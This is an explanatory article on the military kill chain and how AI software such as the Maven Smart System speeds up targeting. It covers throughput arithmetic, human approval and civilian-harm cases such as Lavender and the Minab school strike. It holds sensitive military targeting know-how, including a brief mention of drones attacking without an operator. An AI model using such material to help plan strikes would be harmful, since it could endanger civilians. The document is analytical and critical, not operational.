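# The military kill chain and how AI speeds up targeting decisions

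## The six steps of the kill chain and where the time goes

A kill chain is the sequence of steps an armed force follows to detect a target, strike it and check the result. The best-known version, from the US Air Force, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Officers use it to work out where a strike loses time and where an enemy could interrupt it. Since 2017, when the Pentagon began applying AI to surveillance data through Project Maven, they have also used it to work out which steps software can take over from people.

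Software now does much of the work in some steps, such as finding vehicles in imagery and suggesting which aircraft should strike them. It does far less in others. An aircraft still has to reach the target, and a commander normally still has to approve the attack. How much AI speeds up a strike therefore depends on what share of the time each step took before AI was used.

### One launcher, six steps

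A truck carrying a ballistic missile hides under trees, drives into the open, fires and leaves. This example illustrates the steps of the kill chain, but the definitions come from *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force's official targeting manual.

In the find step, sensors detect a possible target for closer study. For example, a radar aircraft might pick up a large vehicle coming out of a wood. Under the manual, commanders should send sensors where analysts already expect launchers to appear rather than order unfocused searches.

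In the fix step, analysts identify the vehicle and locate it precisely enough to aim a weapon. They point other sensors at it, perhaps a drone's camera, to rule out a fuel tanker or a decoy. They also estimate its window of vulnerability, the time left before it fires and drives off.

Track means keeping continuous watch on the launcher. If it disappears under a motorway bridge, the staff must fix it again and may have to find it again, so losing it can waste all the time already spent. Analysts may also be able to use recorded data to trace the launcher back to the depot it came from, which could be the better target.

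Most of the judgement happens in the target step. Staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, decide what effect they want and match a weapon and an aircraft to it. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and get approval from whoever has the authority to attack. According to the manual, this can be the longest of the six steps because staff must satisfy so many requirements.

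The engage step begins with a final confirmation that the launcher is hostile. The crew must then receive and understand the order to fire, and the weapon must fly to the target.

In the assess step, staff use sensors to examine the result and decide whether to strike again. Armed forces have often done this badly. *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, a history by Air Force Major Smith, describes how NATO spent scarce precision weapons on needless repeat attacks in 1999 because damage reports came too slowly. In Iraq in 2003, the volume of strikes again overwhelmed the people assessing them.

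Only some targets have to go through the six steps quickly. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in the air tasking order, a schedule of missions that usually runs for 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late to include, such as a launcher that appears this morning and will be gone before the next available order takes effect.

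Deliberate and dynamic targeting follow the same steps and differ only in timing. The manual calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile launcher parked in a known garrison, for example, but not on a house that an enemy general entered ten minutes ago. When a strike is rushed, crews may attack with a bomb poorly suited to the job or without the jamming aircraft that would normally protect them, and staff have less time to coordinate. Smith notes that compressed timelines contributed to higher civilian casualties than expected early in the Afghan campaign of 2001–02.

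### From the Scud hunt to "single-digit minutes"

The Air Force became interested in speed after US pilots failed to catch the mobile launchers that Iraq used to fire Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) recounts that finding a launcher took longer than the Iraqi crew needed to shoot and leave. The same aircraft did very well against fixed targets. Other armies learned from this, and in 1999 Serb crews hid their tanks under trees.

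The six-step kill chain began as a prediction about sensors. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, forecast that by about 2025 a military would be able to find, fix, track and target any moving object on the planet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

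In February 2000, General John Jumper, who headed Air Combat Command, set a goal of "single-digit minutes" for the kill chain, from the order to scan a location to bombs on the target. Many people thought this unrealistic. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an essay by an F-15E weapons officer, recalls the rule of thumb at the time: under an hour took skill, under half an hour took skill and luck, and under ten minutes took a crazy person.

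Jumper started from the 1999 air war over Kosovo, where a U-2 spy plane could divert to a new location and send its images to analysts in California, who forwarded them to the operations centre in Vicenza, Italy. Officers there decided whether to strike and passed the details to aircraft already circling nearby. At best, it took 12 minutes to get from scan to strike decision. Jumper's goal also included the time to impact, so the gap he wanted to close was wider than it looks.

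In the same war, targets that needed approval in advance took an average of 14 days. More than a dozen nations had a vote on targets, and better cameras or data links would not have sped up their decisions. According to Smith, approval was also slow because nobody had properly analysed the Serbian military before the war, so target specialists struggled to show their allies why a given strike was necessary.

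By 2003 the dynamic process was much quicker. Benitez describes a strike in Baghdad that April, which began when someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber received orders to divert at 2:48, and its bombs had hit by 3. About four-fifths of that hour passed before the crew received the order. The strike killed other people but not Hussein, whom US troops captured in December. The chain had worked quickly, but either the reported location was wrong or Hussein had moved before the bombs hit.

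### Time per strike and throughput

When measuring the chain's speed, it is easy to confuse time per strike (how long one target takes to pass through the whole chain) with throughput (how many targets a force can process or strike in a day).

The time per strike is the sum of the times its stages take, as the example below illustrates with invented figures. Identification covers the find and fix steps, approval and weapon assignment are both part of the target step, and flight is part of the engage step.

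| Stage | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 120 | 2 |
| Approval | 30 | 30 |
| Weapon assignment | 10 | 1 |
| Flight to target | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **180** | **53** |

Identification has become 60 times faster, but the whole chain is only 3.4 times faster, down from 180 minutes to 53. Approval still takes 30 minutes, so its share of the total has risen from 17% to 57%.

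Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the original time speeds up by a factor of *s*, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). This cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* is. Identification and assignment took 130 of the original 180 minutes, so speeding them up can make the whole process at most 3.6 times faster. Software that did both steps instantly would save only three minutes more than the software in the table.

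Major General Daniel Leaf, who was in charge of the Air Force's operational requirements in 2003, made the same point. If an aircraft is 20 minutes away, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "all the data links in the world" will not give you a nine-minute kill chain. Leaf was nonetheless enthusiastic about data links. In one training flight, he had watched British pilots take about ten minutes to locate a target from spoken directions; in another, F-16 pilots with a basic data link needed less than one minute.

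One remedy is to have the weapon overhead already, which is partly why the Air Force put missiles on its Predator surveillance drones. But against an enemy with strong air defences, aircraft have to fire from further away, so the weapon takes longer to arrive. Benitez calculates that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles.

A force can also save time by overlapping the steps, which Air Force doctrine encourages where possible. If the aircraft in the example sets off while approval is still pending, the total falls from 53 minutes to 33, of which approval accounts for 30. Benitez would go further, because some missiles can take a new target in flight and a crew could therefore fire before anyone has fixed the target's position. He proposes a five-step model (find, fix, fire, finish, feedback) in which the firing step can move, and he treats approval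 as a condition outside the model. That may make a better diagram, but approval would still add to the total time.

Throughput, by contrast, depends on the slowest stage, since many targets can be in the chain at once. Suppose one team identifies targets, one officer approves them, and aircraft are plentiful. At 120 minutes per target, the team can identify 12 a day. AI raises that to 720, but the officer needs 30 minutes per target and can approve only 48. Output rises fourfold, leaving hundreds of candidates waiting. To raise it further, the force can add approving officers, which doesn't make any single strike faster, or have each officer spend less time on each target.

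Most published figures on AI and targeting describe throughput. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, reported that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting new data-sharing tools. That figure comes from *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office. The review also reports that targeting staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Approving that many targets at half an hour each would require more than a hundred officers on duty at all times.

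CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that over 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war. This figure also doesn't show how long any one target took from detection to impact. High throughput doesn't require modern AI, either. Smith writes that in 2003 a dynamic targeting cell of 25 people developed more than 3,000 targets in three weeks, about 140 a day.

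### In, on or out of the loop

Approval is hard to shorten without changing what the approving person does. The usual terms for that person's role come from *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger. With a human in the loop, the machine does its task, then waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

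In a talk recorded in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asked what happens when a Predator drone can find the enemy and attack "without asking for permission". People often picture an autonomous weapon this way, as one machine that does everything, and Scharre has also warned of a "flash war" between such machines. In an earlier War on the Rocks article, he used narrower definitions that separated the degree of human control from the machine's complexity and the kind of decision it automates. The word "autonomous" tends to blur these together. An article in Just Security illustrates the kind of decision by comparing a land mine with a toaster. Both run on simple switches with the human out of the loop, but the toaster worries nobody because of the kind of decision it automates.

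The terms therefore need to be applied to each step separately. In the hunt for the launcher, software might search the imagery with no person involved. An analyst might then have to confirm each detection, which puts a human in the loop for the fix step. A drone might follow the vehicle by itself under supervision, and an officer might have to approve the strike. A missile without a data link would then fly on with nobody able to recall it. Neither "human-controlled" nor "autonomous" would accurately describe all of these steps.

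Moving the officer from in the loop to on the loop, so that the strike goes ahead unless someone objects, cuts the total from 53 minutes to 23. Once identification is fast, no other change on the list saves as much time, so the pressure to go faster will center on the officer's approval.

### From chain to web

Christian Brose used the term more broadly in *The Kill Chain* (2020), the book that did most to bring it to general readers. In his chain, a force must understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. Brose had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain. According to Sukman's (2022) review, Brose argues that the United States is falling behind China in preparing for future war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* traces part of the book's inspiration to a series of war games in 2017 that appeared to show that American dominance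 was gone.

Brose blames a habit of buying platforms, meaning ships, aircraft and vehicles, and neglecting the links between them. A force built on a few very expensive platforms gives an enemy few targets to find and destroy. The missiles that threaten an aircraft carrier cost a tiny fraction of its price, and each platform lost removes several links in the chain at once and takes years to replace. American University's *Book Review* describes his alternative as large numbers of small, cheap, expendable machines that share information and rely increasingly on machine intelligence. An enemy would have to destroy a great many of them to break the chain.

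Brose was also head of strategy at Anduril, which sells autonomous drones and the software that connects them, so his employer stood to gain if the Pentagon took his advice.

Penney (2023) gives a different answer in *Winning the Kill Chain Competition*, written for the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that promotes airpower. She agrees that existing chains are too rigid for a war with China, but wants the Air Force to buy F-35 fighters and B-21 bombers as fast as it can. She argues that an advanced stealth aircraft can carry out every step alone when jamming cuts it off from everyone else.

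Much of the disagreement is about whether the network will keep working. According to NDU Press (2021), Brose accepts that the new technologies will improve the kill chain only if a robust battle network connects them. GAO observes that the Pentagon's attempts to build unified networks have often failed, and RAND's *Book Review* (2020) opens with a discouraging example, the $6 billion that the US military spent on a new tactical radio between 1996 and 2011.

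Both writers have in mind a kill web, a network in which any suitable sensor can pass the target to any suitable weapon. A chain runs from one particular sensor through one headquarters to one weapon, so losing any of them stops the strike. In an example from Penney that would fit the launcher, a satellite finds the target and an aircraft fixes and tracks it. A battle manager on the ground then assigns a bomber, a second satellite guides the bomber's weapon, and another aircraft checks the damage. If the first aircraft is lost, another sensor takes over.

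DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls its version mosaic warfare. The name refers to the way a mosaic survives the loss of some tiles and its maker can rearrange the rest, unlike a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits only one place.

A web can survive damage, and it can also save time because connecting more weapons makes it more likely that one is already close to the target. If that cut the flight in the worked example from 20 minutes to 5, the total would drop from 53 minutes to 38. Connecting more weapons also makes choosing one far more complicated, and Penney expects battle managers to need automated tools to do it. She doubts that everything has to connect to everything else, and she did not expect even early versions of such a force before the early 2030s.

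### What CJADC2 is meant to connect

The Pentagon is trying to build something like this across all its services through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. The effort began in 2019 as JADC2, and "Combined" was added in 2023 when the department brought in allies. CJADC2 is a concept that guides many separate purchases rather than a single product. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the aim as a "network of networks" linking the sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers of every service.

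Analysts in many operations centres do what GAO calls "swivel chair" work, reading data off several screens and typing it into another system. CJADC2 is supposed to bring the data together automatically. Its original slogan was about connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. A document from October 2024 replaced it with 12 functions, including tracking targets over time and across domains, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies.

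GAO's main finding in April 2025 was that, six years into the effort, the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which investments supported CJADC2 and no way to measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, could not explain how their projects contributed. Experiments had produced useful results, but the lessons did not reach other units, so one unit could spend months on a problem that another had already solved.

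Some obstacles have little to do with technology. Officials told GAO that secrecy rules caused some of the longest delays in sharing data. One database important to cooperation with Australia and Britain was marked off-limits to all foreigners. The United States also cannot put two allies on the same network unless they have agreed to share data with each other, even if it has agreements with both. The team in charge of CJADC2 told GAO that such problems lay outside its authority, and GAO could find nobody else working on several of them. This is a serious weakness for a kill web, because connecting a sensor doesn't help if its data can't legally be shared.

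GAO recommended building the framework, sharing the lessons, and identifying and dealing with the obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open. A separate audit by the DoD Inspector General (2025) found progress in sharing information with allies, but no clearly defined standard for when the system connecting them would count as fully working.

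The Pentagon planned to raise spending on the budget line that pays for command software from about $240 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). In the budget documents behind that report, officials described the existing deployments as "fragmented". Most of the money would go to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that has become the main tool serving CJADC2. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Despite the planned increase, the department told DefenseScoop in August 2026 that it was still evaluating how to organise and buy its command-and-control programmes.

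## How AI speeds up finding, choosing and striking targets

Much of the time that AI saves in the kill chain is time analysts used to spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said in 2026 that his analysts had once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan also recorded more video than anyone could watch, and CSIS notes that some of it was never reviewed. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is meant to solve both problems.

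### From sensor feed to strike order

MSS puts the feeds on one map. It can combine data such as drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and documents, and Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. For the missile launcher under the trees, this would cover the find step and part of the fix step.

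An officer can then select the confirmed target and ask what could hit it. The software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once the officer chooses one and gets approval, the order goes out from the same screen, and staff watch the result through the same feeds. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), MSS can go through the damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

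Language models came later, when Palantir began connecting MSS to Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Computer vision handles images, but much of targeting is reading and paperwork. With a language model, an analyst can ask questions about the data in plain English, summarise intelligence reports, draft possible courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Another tool helps staff check which intelligence they may release to which ally, one of the delays GAO complained about. An NPR interview preserved by Stealth Edit Watch describes Claude as able to help with everything except sign-off. Such help could matter more than faster detection, since the target step can be the longest of the six. The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over its military use.

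### Google, Palantir and Anduril

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video. Cukor wanted Google to supply the algorithms and a map display. Pigman (2026) recounts in *AI at war* that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work in 2018 and several engineers resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons work, though it has since dropped that restriction.

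Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he knew from Afghanistan. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, said that Palantir took about six months to develop a pilot version of what became MSS, in competition with other firms. Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that worked on the algorithms. Anduril joined in 2018 with software for combining sensor data, and in December 2024 it agreed with Palantir to link its sensor network to MSS.

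In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget. Manson reported that this would happen by the end of September.

Palantir also supplies some of the evidence about how MSS is doing, and outsiders can rarely check it. The company says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and calculated that there would be roughly 80,000 a year later. But in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, broadcast in the fifth week of the war, Manson put the number at just over 25,000 accounts. Unless the two figures measure different things, growth had been much slower than Palantir said.

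### How fast is it?

The best-known efficiency claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop MSS. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, writes that about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. She does not say whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the time each took or how often the cell was right. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, with no enemy shooting back or sheltering among civilians.

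The headcounts are also hard to compare. Smith says the 2003 dynamic targeting cell had only 25 people, so the figure of 2,000 presumably includes the many others who fed it information. The corps had help too, from company engineers who worked beside the soldiers during the exercises and from other organisations that supplied the satellite images.

In the first of these exercises, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes. By 2024 the reported time was under one minute, which is too short to include much flight time. That figure also doesn't apply to every target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* presents it as an achievement that the corps could review a sensitive target within two hours. One senior targeting officer gave Manson a more modest estimate of his own speed, 80 targets an hour with Maven compared with 30 without it.

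The largest reported increases come from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which develops Maven's computer vision. They told Manson that computer vision had raised the daily number of targets from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. The increase to 5,000 was reported by only one official, who was unnamed. Accounts also differ on what was counted. Hvylya describes American forces "hitting" that many targets, whereas GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could "process" them, which may include targets that an analyst rejects.

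Strike counts from the 2026 war with Iran allow a rough check. The opening day's total was over 1,000 targets, but American forces averaged about 340 a day over 38 days, striking more than 13,000 in all by the White House's count. After three weeks, CSIS put the pace at 300 to 500 a day. Nothing published suggests that any day's total came close to 5,000.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. Manson was more cautious, telling Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". An opening day is the easiest time to hit a long list of targets, because planners have had weeks to draw it up and the aircraft and missiles are already in position. For these strikes, AI mainly saves staff work before the war, and the time from detection to impact hardly matters.

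Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was describing his own company's product when he said that 50 to 100 people took six months to do this kind of planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war, while for Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures imply a gain of more than a thousandfold per target. The NGA officials' figures, which are also unverified, imply a gain of about fiftyfold.

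If the software really can process 5,000 targets a day, something else must have held the Iran campaign to 340. Aircraft, crews, tankers and precision weapons are limited. Commanders have to approve attacks, and staff need new images to decide whether to strike again. There are also fewer worthwhile targets left as a war goes on. The White House count included 1,450 industrial targets, and finding a factory in seconds gains little because it will still be there next week.

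Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his own worry was computing power. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That figure shows how heavily staffs relied on the software, but it doesn't measure how many good targets the software produced.

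### Accuracy and the problem of rare targets

Maven's first algorithms often failed. They examined each video frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the algorithms. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that, a week into the first combat trials in the Middle East, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. Manson's book, however, puts the first generation's accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain. In early 2024 she reported for Bloomberg that XVIII Airborne Corps analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven.

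Those figures are old, and the models have improved since, but the public has little newer data. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed in Iran.

Such percentages also depend on what the software has to recognise. At one point Microsoft found it too hard to tell finer categories apart and settled for two, people and vehicles. An algorithm can label people very accurately without helping anyone tell fighters from civilians.

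Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets, and it detects 90% of the targets but wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It will flag 90 targets and 495 vehicles that are not targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
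| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged vehicles, or 15%, are targets. The software still classified 95% of all the vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The detector still saves time. At a minute per vehicle, an analyst would need 167 hours to look at all 10,000 but less than ten hours to look at the 585 it flags. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 targets and about 25 false alarms, provided that its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. They are often related, because a good decoy can fool both. If a hurried staff skipped these checks and treated every flagged vehicle as a target, about five of every six strikes would hit the wrong vehicle.

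A strike can also be wrong even when the detection is correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but on Barakat's account the mistake was in judging what it was doing there.

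The same investigation, published with The Intercept in November 2026, examined whether Maven had changed the harm to civilians in Somalia by comparing the two years before it arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the 2.4-fold rise in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

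The comparison can't show that Maven was the cause. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. The study doesn't compare Somalia with a similar country without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If analysts had stopped using the early algorithms, as Manson says, some of the strikes counted as "after Maven" may not have involved Maven at all.

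The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warned that Airwars' more recent data may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The US military has acknowledged only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167.

Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. But because of the same gaps in the evidence, nobody can rule out that harm would have been worse without it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

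### The last stretch in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in connecting cheap sensors to cheap weapons. Its Delta software puts drone video, satellite images and troop reports on a shared map. Another program, GIS Arta, assigns each target to the gun best placed to hit it. Its developers have said this cut the wait for artillery fire from about 20 minutes to one. American help also sped up some strikes. In one case Manson described to Democracy Now!, US staff reported a suspected mobile missile launcher and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. This single case was picked because it went well, but the time covers everything from the tip-off to impact, which few published figures do.

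In the engage step, AI mostly helps small attack drones hit their targets after losing their radio link. Jamming or low ground often cuts the connection just before impact. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows the target's image for the last few hundred metres. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

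This barely speeds up a single flight, but it reduces the number of flights needed to hit a target. A crew that sends one drone at a time needs almost seven on average if each has a 15% chance of hitting, and 1.3 if each has a 75% chance. If each flight takes 15 minutes, the average time to a hit drops from 100 minutes to 20.

Many drone makers still leave the choice of target to the pilot. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone with a cheap camera could easily attack its own side, and someone has to be accountable for a strike on civilians. Removing the pilot's choice would save only seconds in a flight of many minutes. However, in 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator.

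The Pentagon wanted the same kind of weapon in large numbers. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. This was close to the force Brose had called for, and his employer, Anduril, was one of the suppliers. By the August 2025 deadline the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds, not thousands. Some of the systems were expensive or unfinished, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together. It then handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

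### Cheaper prediction, scarcer judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as a way to make prediction easier. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from available data, such as whether the vehicle under the trees is a launcher. As prediction gets easier, armed forces use more of it. For it to be useful, they also need more good data and more judgement about what they want and which mistakes they can accept. Automation works well where the data are good and the aims are clear, but forces that automate with poor data do so too early, and an enemy has good reason to make the data worse.

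Software can estimate the chance that a flagged vehicle is a target, but a person has to decide how bad it would be to hit the wrong one. In the false-alarm example, a flagged vehicle has a 15% chance of being a target, so striking it makes sense only to someone who thinks hitting the wrong vehicle is less than a fifth as bad as hitting the right one is good. After the second check, a strike would make sense even if hitting the wrong vehicle were about three times as bad as hitting the right one is good.

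Maven's history also supports their argument about data. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, and the Pentagon judged only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms fit for use in Ukraine. In 2025 the NGA signed a contract worth up to $708 million just for labelling. Probasco found that operators in Scarlet Dragon switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, which required them to know what a good result looked like.

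The best reply starts from Cukor's figure of 97% for the share of analysts' time spent fetching data. Most of the work MSS removes is searching and retyping rather than judgement. An analyst who spends 3% of an eight-hour day on analysis has 14 minutes for it, and halving the time spent fetching data would raise that to more than four hours. On this view, MSS does speed up the process and leaves people more time to think, which Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument doesn't rule out. The extra time to think depends on whether commanders use the time saved to consider each target for longer or to handle more targets. Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave 72 seconds per decision for a cell of 20 people, each deciding separately.

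## What human approval amounts to when targeting speeds up

Reviewers have little time for each target even at a pace well below the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Suppose 20 people work a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, about as many as American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. If one person reviews each target, they have an average of 14.4 minutes to do it. If two people have to check every target, each has 7.2 minutes.

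A reviewer with 14 minutes can compare new and old satellite photographs or search the web for the address. But if every file on the screen draws on the same faulty database, an hour of rereading won't expose the fault. The value of human approval therefore depends on what reviewers can see and how well they judge when to believe the software, as well as how long they have.

### Two air defence failures

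Air defence crews faced this problem decades ago, because an incoming missile leaves them only minutes or seconds to decide. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard.

Accounts differ on what the ship's Aegis combat system had shown the crew. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis gave the crew correct readings but did not label the aircraft an airliner. It recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds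 between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence crews made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the software classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it.

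Telling crews to trust the software more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the three airmen. Crews need to know in which situations a particular system goes wrong. That is harder to teach, and crews get less practice at it when the system rarely fails.

### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the dispute has been over how much people checked targets. The Israeli military used two decision-support systems there: Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on both for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Intelligence officers told him in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that it was wrong about 10% of the time. They said reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm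 that the target was a man.

On those figures, one person could review the whole list in 206 hours. About 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, and checking that a target was male would remove hardly any of them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, write in a footnote that the early claim about decisions made in seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

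If they are right, longer reviews would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had already decided how many mistakes to tolerate. The footnote doesn't give the time reviewers actually spent.

### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US target data still listed the site as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base.

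The building had once belonged to that base. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post and published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that it gained a separate entrance between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows a play area there by 2017.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

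Intelligence officers should check the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data against newer imagery when the data is old, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. The imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old. The article adds that Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the agency.

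Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally review a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can have software compare old and new images. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this comparison before the Minab strike, or whether Central Command used "target vetting", an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence.

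The missiles then hit their planned targets. According to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*, Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

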